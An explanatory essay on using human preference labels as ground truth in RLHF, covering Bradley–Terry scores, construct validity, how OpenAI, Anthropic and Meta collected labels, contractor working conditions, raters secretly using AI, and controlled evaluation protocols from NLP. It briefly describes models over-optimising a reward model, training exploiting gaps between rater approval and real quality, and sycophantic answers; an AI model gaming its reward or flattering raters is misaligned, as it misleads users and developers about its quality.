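# Human preference labels as ground truth, compared with controlled evaluation protocols

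## What a preference label is, and what treating it as ground truth means

A preference label is a record that a person judged one AI model's answer better than another's, or gave an answer a score. These people, called raters, may be contractors, crowd workers, experts or ordinary users. AI developers use the labels to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that raters are likely to prefer. They also use them to compare finished models by counting how often raters prefer each model's answers.

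In both uses the label often serves as ground truth, meaning the standard against which other judgments count as right or wrong. Whether labels are suitable for this depends partly on what question they are supposed to answer and on how people produced them. Ordinary labelling is often quick and loosely specified. A controlled protocol is a labelling procedure that researchers fix in advance to limit known sources of error, for instance by hiding which model wrote which answer, shuffling the order of the answers, training the raters, or showing them some items twice.

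### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two possible chatbot replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, calling the stress normal and suggesting one quick run-through and picking the one or two points the audience should remember. Suppose a rater reads both and chooses the warmer one.

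The resulting record contains only the prompt, the two replies and which one the rater preferred. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes that developers who collected answers on an eight-point scale still reduced them to a binary signal for training. The record omits the rater's reasons. She may have liked the sympathy, found the advice more usable, or assumed the longer reply was more careful. Her choice means that she preferred the warm reply to the one alternative on the screen, not that the reply is correct. In other comparisons, both answers may be wrong.

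Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such records to change a model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model that continues text, and trained it further on example answers written by raters. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, giving between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number instead of text, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Finally, the main model wrote answers to prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the main model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty for drifting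 too far from the starting model guarded against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the quality it stands for does not.

No rater takes part in that last stage. InstructGPT had rankings for about 33,000 prompts, but its reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The choice about the panicking speaker therefore affects the trained model only through what the reward model generalised from it. The trained model becomes more sympathetic in conversations that nobody rated if the reward model learned to favour sympathy, or wordier if it learned to favour length.

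Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative to training a separate reward model, adjusts the main model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but it depends just as heavily on the label. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a check on the result replaces the rater's choice.

Developers also use preference labels to evaluate finished models. The main metric for InstructGPT was how often raters preferred its answers to those of a baseline model. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. If raters share a bias toward confident prose, for example, a model can be rewarded for it in training and then score higher for it in evaluation, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not expose the bias.

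### From choices to scores

To train on wins, or to rank by them, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives every answer (or every chatbot) a score r and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a win rate of 50%. Inverting the formula converts a win rate back to a score gap: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, the odds are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 2.7, or about 1.0. A gap of 2 corresponds to a win rate of 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves all the predicted win rates the same, so only the gaps are meaningful, and a high score by itself does not show that an answer is good.

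Training a reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln P(chosen beats rejected). Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply 1.0 above the blunt one. If the rater chose the warm reply, the loss is 0.31. If she chose the blunt one, the loss is 1.31, and training will push the two scores closer together. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true or why the rater chose it, so a careless choice counts as much as a considered one.

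The formula also places all responses on a single scale. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2 and beat it 88% of the time. If raters collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scale can represent their preferences, and the model will fit scores that only approximate their choices.

### Construct, reliability and validity

The social sciences have terms for discussing whether the scores measure anything beyond what raters tend to pick. A construct is the quality a measurement is meant to capture. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well the measurement captures the construct.

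Driving ability is a construct, something nobody can observe directly, so licensing authorities infer it from tests. A multiple-choice test on road signs is likely to be reliable, since a candidate who takes it twice in one week should get about the same mark. But it has poor validity as a measure of driving ability, because people can pass it without ever having driven. A road test is more valid, but it is less reliable if the result depends on the examiner.

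*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on using language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Collecting more preference labels can reduce the effect of random errors, such as those caused by carelessness, but it cannot remove a systematic error, such as a preference for long answers that annotators share. Length would then be a confounder, a feature that affects the label but isn't what the label is meant to measure.

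For chatbots, the construct is usually something like helpfulness or harmlessness, and developers often leave it undefined. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate two steps that are easy to merge. The first is to narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition, and the second is to build an instrument that measures what was defined. Their running example is text that demeans social groups, which they break down into countable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, before anyone writes instructions for raters. Asking raters to pick the more helpful answer skips the first step and leaves each rater to define helpfulness.

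Such an instrument is hard to check because an abstract concept has no directly observable, universally agreed labels to compare it with. Wallach and colleagues add that common use does not make labels valid. Researchers have to gather indirect evidence about whether the measure covers everything the concept includes, agrees with other measures of the same concept, and predicts what it should. For the two replies to the nervous speaker, testing prediction might mean finding out whose presentation went better.

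### Three claims inside "ground truth"

In his book, Lambert asks the reader which of two chatbots wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. People call labels on both kinds of question "ground truth", as well as labels on questions that somebody simply had to decide.

With the poems, the label is meant to measure the reader's preference itself. She may click the wrong button, but no expert can tell her that she is mistaken about which poem she likes more. Unless she misclicked, her label is ground truth about her own taste, but a developer who wants to know other readers' taste has to ask a fair sample of them.

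When raters compare diagnoses, by contrast, their preference label is evidence about which illness the patient has. If two chatbots propose different illnesses for the same symptoms, the raters' choice doesn't change which one, if either, is correct, so even a sincere and unanimous panel can be wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on what the raters know and what information they were given. A doctor's choice may be good evidence about the illness, while a layperson's may mostly reflect which answer reads better.

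Some labels count as correct by convention. A benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, needs an answer key that someone has to write. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes a 2020 paper on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues, which defined its "ground-truth task" as producing short summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Stipulating a key this way is legitimate, and it lets different teams compare their results. But a system that scores 90% has agreed with the people who wrote the key 90% of the time, which doesn't establish that its summaries are good.

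How to treat disagreement between raters depends on what they are judging. Suppose two of three raters prefer answer A. If the question is a matter of taste, the split is the finding, and discarding the minority view loses information. If it is a diagnosis, at least one rater is wrong, and a better-informed opinion helps more than recounting the votes. If the labels form a benchmark's answer key, the organisers may accept or overrule the majority, as long as they follow a stated rule.

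Coyne distinguishes three similar roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, which is close to the conventional key. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature" with standing to decide how a system should behave. This last role goes well beyond liking a poem, since it means deciding for other people. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could ever have such standing, but he thinks a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

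Real labelling tasks mix these roles. In the presentation example, the appeal of a warm tone is a matter of taste, whether one run-through beats several is a matter of fact, and someone has to decide how much each should count. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that a rater cannot tell from this whether to apply the company's policy, her own view or her community's, so the labels become a mixture of all three. He proposes splitting the judgment into separate dimensions and choosing the rater's role for each. That seems right, though it means more questions per item, and someone still has to weigh the dimensions against one another.

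Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and they did not claim to have found a universal standard. Problems arise when people read "preferred" as "better" without asking in what respect. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as one of incentives, because a reward model learns from human approval instead of from how desirable an answer is, and training can exploit any difference between the two.

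### What the pipeline assumes

RLHF is rooted in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. Casper and colleagues write the standard model of a label as y = f(H, x, ε), where y is the feedback, H is a human whose desires are assumed to be consistent with some reward function, x is the examples she sees, and ε is random noise. They warn that real feedback departs from this model in several ways. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the pipeline: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

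**The rater has a preference.** This assumption requires her to have a view before anyone asks, or at least one that she would form again in the same way. She should give the same answer next week and under an equivalent wording, and it should fit with her related opinions and her behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept a looser version, in which a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference and training on it can be defensible. The assumption fails when a rater has no opinion on the question but answers anyway. Survey researchers have documented such answers, called non-attitudes, since the 1960s. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish them from real ambivalence, because a rater torn between two good replies and a rater choosing at random both produce a win rate of 50%.

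**The task must capture the preference.** The rater needs to see everything that bears on the judgment, have time to weigh it, and use an interface that does not bias the choice. She must also read the criterion as the designers meant it. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so they could rank the replies to the nervous speaker differently. Each rater could still be consistent, so showing them the same pair twice would not reveal the problem. It can also be unclear whose preference the task records, because the rater usually did not write the prompt and her label is partly a guess at what a stranger wanted. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges this gap.

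**Aggregation recovers the true signal** only if there is a common signal to recover and raters' errors are largely independent. If there is a right answer and each rater independently finds it 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. But if a shared misconception leaves each rater right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the label worse. By the same calculation, a majority of eleven is then right only 25% of the time.

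Where there is no single right answer, the average preference may not match any individual rater's. A 60% win rate for A gives the same score gap, 0.4, whether every rater leans slightly towards A or 60% of raters always want A and 40% always want B. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one rater, to save money, so the reward model averaged across different people and prompts, and no one could tell which of these situations applied.

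Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should examine the assumptions in this order, because no method of combining labels can recover a preference that the rater never had or the task never recorded. They accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, probably satisfy all three. They are concerned about contested, value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

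## How companies collect preference labels

Three early papers describe in some detail how companies collected their preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) covered OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic trained an early chat assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) did the same for Meta's chat model. Newer models replaced all three systems long ago, and the companies may collect labels quite differently now.

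| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Early assistant (Anthropic) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus contractors from Upwork | Workers from outside vendors |
| Who wrote the prompts | OpenAI's customers and the raters | The raters | The raters |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 7, then rank four to nine answers | Choose between two answers at each turn of a conversation and mark how strong the preference is | Choose between two answers and mark the strength on four levels |
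| Amount | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% among the training raters | About 63% between raters and researchers | Higher for clearly different answers than for similar ones |

Meta's and OpenAI's totals are hard to compare. Each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons required a separate choice. InstructGPT's rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties, but all the pairs in a ranking came from one person's reading of one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well.

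### Screening the raters

OpenAI chose its raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had also labelled. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tests and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but these were soft cutoffs and it used its judgment to make the final choice. In Coyne's terms, this method suits raters who are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it works less well for raters who are meant to speak for the public, because it filters out people who disagree with the researchers. The 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey were mostly under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi,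 at 22% each.

Anthropic screened its labelers for good writing. It first identified the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Researchers then judged how sophisticated and varied these workers' conversations were, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also be better at telling which answer was more helpful.

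Anthropic's data give that guess little support. The company had workers review one another's conversations and compared their performance as reviewers with researchers' spot-checks of their writing. The two measures agreed poorly. Both were noisy, so the result isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to treat fluent writing as proof of good judgment.

Researchers more commonly check raters with gold labels, which they make carefully for a small set of items and mix into every rater's workload. Bai and colleagues explained that this suited their project badly because each rater was holding a different open-ended conversation and the models kept changing. When raters reviewed each other's choices, those who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so selecting for agreement would have penalised harder conversations. Anthropic did without such checks, and Bai and colleagues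 noted that they got their results "without sophisticated data quality controls".

### What the raters had to judge

At Anthropic and Meta, raters wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they meant. But someone paid to invent a question may not need the answer. OpenAI took many of its prompts from customers, which brought the data closer to real use, but raters then had to infer what the customer wanted. OpenAI asked them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

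OpenAI also gave raters different instructions for training and final evaluation. For the training labels, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order and asked raters to favour a less truthful or more harmful answer only if it was much more helpful, the difference in truth or harm was slight, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. A rater could therefore follow both sets of instructions correctly and label the same pair in opposite ways.

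Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In its longer instructions, it warned them that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites, and asked them to check specific claims. Raters still often preferred answers with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, but they called a dead link probably one of the simplest "lies" to expose. If raters missed those, their choices are weak evidence about claims that take longer to check.

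In a separate task, Anthropic's raters tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of its two answers. The conversation then continued from that answer, so it tended to get worse. Anthropic collected about 44,000 comparisons this way. Bai and colleagues later thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommended having raters choose the better answer instead.

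Meta gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a separate reward model for each, because an answer such as bomb-making instructions can be helpful to the person asking and still be unsafe. In the safety task, raters also marked whether each answer was safe. Meta then left out every example in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer. That may be sensible policy, but it meant Meta discarded preferences that contradicted its own belief about what people prefer.

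### From four levels of preference to two

All three companies collected more detail than which answer won, and then discarded some of it. Anthropic excluded comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength of each preference by adding a margin to the loss, so the reward model had to score a strongly preferred answer further above the rejected one. In the earlier example, a score gap of 1.0 in the right direction gave a loss of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.69, and training pushes the scores further apart.

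For a later model, Meta trained only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Dropping the closer pairs removes many labels that are little better than guesses. But the reward model then learns mostly from easy comparisons, although it will have to score close ones during reinforcement learning.

Llama 2's reward model predicted raters' choices less accurately when their preferences were weaker. Meta tested it on 1,000 comparisons set aside from each batch. On helpfulness, it predicted the rater's choice in 80.7% of the comparisons marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

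Meta treated this accuracy as an important proxy for the quality of the finished chatbot, and argued that "the ranking task of the reward has no ambiguity". That is true only if the rater's choice is correct by definition. When a rater has marked herself unsure, a reward model that disagrees with her may not be wrong.

### Who agreed with whom

The raters who produced OpenAI's training labels had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the test, to see whether people outside the training group liked the model's answers. This group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign here that screening raised agreement.

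Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. The closest comparable figure comes from OpenAI's earlier study of summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), in which raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues described Anthropic's figure as poor by comparison. The task may explain part of the gap, since choosing between two replies in a long conversation on any subject is probably harder than comparing two summaries of a text. The baseline for both figures is about 50%, the agreement expected from someone choosing at random between two answers.

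### Contract work in 2025 and 2026

In Anthropic's 2022 select group, only four of the 28 people who answered its survey had a graduate or professional degree. By 2026, vendors were recruiting programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that supply such people to AI developers. Applicants do a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses their technical answers, pacing and hesitations. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate shows that many people want the work, but it doesn't measure how well those accepted judge answers.

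*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. It draws on instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what they think the user wanted, and rates and critiques a set of answers. Some tasks include a summary of the user's previous requests to ChatGPT.

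This gives the rater more context than the InstructGPT procedure does. The written summary is also a sensible addition because it records the rater's guess about the user's intention, so a reviewer can question it. The construct being rated is still broad. Under one guide, an answer should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

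OpenAI told Cox that it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, but acknowledged that some sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review conversations. According to The Insider, a Russian-language news site that summarized the investigation, Anthropic said that it uses only conversations from users who have opted in, and removes account identifiers first. The Insider also reports that one North American reviewer on the OpenAI project earned more than $50 an hour.

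Pay and time limits affect labels because they determine how carefully raters can work. Bianet spoke to a communications freelancer, identified by the pseudonym Victoria, who worked through a vendor for a leading AI developer. She said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started, and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile, the number of people on the project tripled, and they had to compete for tasks. Under such rules, a rater who takes the time to check a doubtful claim may not be paid for the task.

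This is one person's account of one project, but Anthropic had noticed a milder version of the same incentive. It paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and many Upwork contractors by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster, but Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork. *How Humans Help LLMs*, a 2025 paper on paying and assessing raters, assumes in its mathematical model that unmonitored raters save effort by choosing at random. That assumption is surely too pessimistic for many raters, but it explains why vendors spend money on reviewers.

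Google has faced public complaints from the people who rate its Gemini models, many of whom work for GlobalLogic, an outside contractor. Half a dozen people who had worked there told The Christian Science Monitor that the job was disheartening. The Nation (2025) reported that employees published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and more job security. It also quoted a person working with the raters, who estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment. That September, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic after several had complained about differences in pay, according to the news agency AFP.

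Complaints about how the work is organised are more relevant to label quality. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report published by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems of US data workers. A union has an interest in documenting grievances, and workers who have them are more likely to come forward, so the report is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

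Some widely cited complaints about data work concern other kinds of labelling. For example, the research organisation SOMO points to workers in the Philippines who labelled data for self-driving cars and said that Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum wage. Their treatment matters, but it reveals little about how people compare chatbot answers.

### Raters who use AI, and one who stopped trying

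A week after the Project Lily article, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors had handed part of their rating work to AI. He spoke to three people on OpenAI projects and obtained more internal documents, one of which showed that some projects had more than ten thousand workers. All three people said the rules forbid using AI, and two said people had lost work for breaking them. One of the three had used AI to get through tasks and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work.

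On these projects, a second group of contractors checks the raters' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. These reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the guidelines describe as unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. They also cannot tell a rater why they suspect her, because she could use that information to hide her AI use. This makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest rater whose writing resembles AI output to defend herself. Most of these signs appear only in written text, so reviewers have no writing to check when a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on that one.

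Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. In that reply, Mercor did not say how many people it has removed, or whether it discards or replaces the labels they had already submitted.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

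Four anonymous accounts can show that something happens, but not how often. Their claims about AI use are well supported, because the internal rules and Mercor's reply both confirm the ban, and Mercor describes removals as its standard response. Cox's article invited contractors to get in touch, so his sources are not a random sample, and one source's claim that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands is an impression. The sabotage claim rests on one person's word, and it is unclear which companies' models were affected.

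The contractor's doubt about its effect is partly justified. If careful raters would choose A over B 73% of the time, the score gap is about 1.0. If 10% of raters choose at random instead, A's win rate falls to 70.7% and the gap to 0.88. If the same 10% always choose B because they think it is worse, A's win rate falls to 65.7% and the gap to 0.65. A stays ahead in both cases, but the calculation assumes that each comparison has many raters and that bad raters are spread evenly. Most comparisons at OpenAI in 2022 had only one rater, so no one else could outvote a bad one. On a project like Anthropic's, where about 20 people supplied 80% of the data, one careless rater could account for 4% of it.

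Hidden AI use by raters could be harder to average out than random clicking. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its errors and stylistic biases, so the labels will partly reflect the chatbot's preferences while the developer believes they are human.

Experimental evidence suggests that a ban alone does not solve this. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use*, researchers asked 161 workers on the crowd-work site Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, and used a classifier to detect which summaries came from a language model. Asking workers not to use language models reduced the practice, as did making it more cumbersome, but it remained common. The temptation was probably greater than it would be when choosing between two answers, because writing a summary is more tedious. Summarising is closer to writing the critiques on Project Lily.

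Some developers use AI in the labelling process. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, describes a guideline for human raters that included passages on using language models and searching the web. The team also had language models label further comparisons, giving them up to eight examples of labelled pairs and the same guideline, with those passages removed where they did not apply.

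### Why developers accept these conditions

The main argument for fast, loosely controlled labelling is that it produces a lot of data. Meta found that its reward models kept improving as it added comparisons, with no sign of levelling off at over a million. Anthropic, which collected fewer labels, hoped that a varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, intensively checked dataset. Neither company tested more careful labelling at the same cost, so these results show that the fast approach works but don't show whether it works better.

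Speed matters because labels go out of date. A reward model learns from the answers that raters saw, and once the main model improves, it writes kinds of answers that the reward model wasn't trained on. Meta therefore collected labels in weekly batches, and before each round of training it gathered new labels for answers from the latest version of its chatbot. A study that took six months to design and run would have evaluated a model that Meta had already replaced.

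Real conversations also contain requests that study designers would not think to include. Project Lily's contractors see what people ask ChatGPT, along with some of the context. When a company changes how it wants a model to behave, it can rewrite the guidelines and get new labels quickly. OpenAI's contractors now check that answers are not too sycophantic and do not present ChatGPT as a person. But labels from before and after such a change reflect different criteria, and a developer who pools them will train on both.

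These advantages depend on who does the labeling. Meta observed that model performance varied markedly with the platform or vendor that supplied the data, and concluded that developers should check the data even when they pay a vendor for it. Companies are moving towards credentialed experts partly because the questions have become harder, such as which of two legal arguments would hold up. Developers also have experts write grading criteria, which list what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, for other people or models to apply. The Skywork team similarly recorded, for each comparison, the qualities the answer should have and how objective and controversial the question was. Such criteria preserve some of the reasoning that a choice between two answers leaves out.

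### What developers disclose about label quality

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an agreement rate and said which groups it compared. For Llama 2, Meta later published the number of comparisons, their average length and the accuracy of its reward models at each strength of preference. It also reported that raters agreed more often on clearly different answers, but gave no rate with that claim. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a process for analysing label quality and sending feedback to raters, but that description includes no agreement rate either.

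High reward-model accuracy does not show that raters judged carefully, because a model can also predict their choices well if they all favoured longer answers. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know how many people rated each comparison, how often they agreed and with whom, and what proportion of labels the developer threw out and why. For contract work like that described by Cox, it would also help to know how many raters the vendor removed, how long they had worked before removal, and whether their labels stayed in the training data.

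## What a controlled protocol does differently

The best evidence on what a controlled protocol achieves comes from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for working with text. NLP researchers have long asked people to rate machine translations, summaries and stories. The systems they tested were much weaker than current chatbots, but their findings about how people read and judge text are probably less dated.

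Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-rate entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowd workers with English teachers as raters of very short stories.

### Before the rating starts

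A controlled study begins with an explicit definition of the construct, so that raters don't each supply their own. Freitag and colleagues had translators highlight the errors in each segment, usually a sentence, and label each error with a category and a severity. A major error added 5 points to the score, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A translation with one mistranslated word, one awkward phrase and the wrong style of quotation mark would score 6.1, where 0 is perfect, and the labels would show what the rater thought was wrong.

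Such a scheme takes work to write and involves disputable choices. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with telling the systems apart. That is a reasonable statistical criterion, but it doesn't show that readers mind a mistranslation five times as much as an awkward phrase.

Splitting a broad question into narrower ones can also help. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) examined whether German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. When raters were asked this as a single question in a pilot, they barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.175 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed these groups negatively.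 Agreement in the next pilot was 0.49 on a similar statistic. The pilots may have differed in other ways, so the new questions may not explain the whole increase. Splitting the question also showed the team that raters disagreed mostly over what counted as negative.

The next step is to choose the items, which should be the same for every system because otherwise one can do well by getting easier material. WMT had rated a different subset of documents for each system. Freitag and colleagues instead gave each translator a set of documents and all ten translations of each. This also reduced the effect of strict raters. The harshest English–German rater gave error scores 23% above the average and the most lenient 15% below it, but both had marked all ten translations of each document they were given. The task is tedious, however, and a fixed set of documents may leave out kinds of text that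 matter to users.

Including some items whose quality is known independently of the ratings also helps. Both 2021 studies mixed in work by humans, which the researchers expected to be better than the machine output of the time. Similar scores for the two would have been a reason to doubt the ratings.

Raters should have the skills needed to judge the quality being measured. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. Platform reputation scores are a poor way to find better raters. According to Karpinska and colleagues, employers on Mechanical Turk rarely reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers have approval rates of 98% or more. Experts can cost less than expected. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers, $187.50 from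 teachers the researchers knew and $262.50 from teachers hired on Upwork. Doctors or lawyers would presumably cost more than teachers.

In a study with too few ratings, chance can look like a difference between systems. To find out how many were enough, Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing ratings from their full set and checking whether the systems ranked in the same order. They aimed for an average rank correlation of 0.9, which for ten systems means ordering about 43 of the 45 possible pairs the same way. That took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, so a sample large enough for one task can be far too small for another. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings, rating three consecutive sentences from many documents worked better than rating longer passages from fewer.

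Training and testing raters reduces errors from unfamiliarity. The teachers in the story study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent standard, but most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. For the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight German speakers, gave them a 50-comment qualification test and kept six.

Training does not always produce high agreement, however. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to classify sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging people or evaluating things, but still did not reach high agreement. The students were not native English speakers and had little time in the course to discuss disagreements, but the categories also overlap. A senior researcher labelled 440 sentences as the gold standard, which gave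 the project a consistent key but did not show that other experts would have chosen the same labels.

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters more closely and kept in close contact with them. These raters agreed with the researchers more often than Anthropic's raters later agreed with Anthropic's researchers, though part of the gap may be because summarisation was an easier task.

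### While people rate

Hiding which system wrote an answer keeps a rater's opinion of the company or model out of the label. Randomising the order stops a system from gaining or losing because raters always saw it first, or always when they were tired. Freitag and colleagues removed the systems' names and showed each translator both the documents and the systems in a different random order. Both measures take little effort once the software works.

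Karpinska and colleagues controlled this less well. Their teachers rated 200 human-written stories and, a week later, 200 stories by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so differences between the two sets of ratings could come partly from the order. The researchers also didn't tell the teachers that a machine had written the second set. This protected the ratings from prejudice against machines, but it made the task slower and odder, because the teachers spent time trying to work out what the author had meant by the stranger passages.

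Repeated items show whether a rater is consistent, and trick items with a known answer show whether she is paying attention. *COMPASS*, a 2022 paper on a tool for novelists, describes an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers answered eleven questions about stories, including one trick question on which their performance was close to random guessing. Such items use up paid time without adding new labels, and experienced raters may learn to spot them.

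Timing is another check. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions, because workers often accept several tasks at once, which can inflate the working times Amazon records. One worker in the story study averaged 360 seconds per story in Amazon's records, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. That would mean reading roughly 600 words a minute, with no time left to choose four ratings. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds eliminated 42% of ratings on average. Researchers need to fix such a rule beforehand, since if they choose it afterwards they can, even unintentionally, pick the cutoff that gives the result they hoped for.

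Raters should also judge independently. If they see one another's answers, they may copy a confident colleague's mistake, and a majority vote will then count that mistake several times. Collecting several independent judgments per comment takes more work, so Hakimi and colleagues did it only for evaluation, where it mattered most. They collected three or six labels for each of the 1,200 evaluation comments and one for each of the 3,800 training comments.

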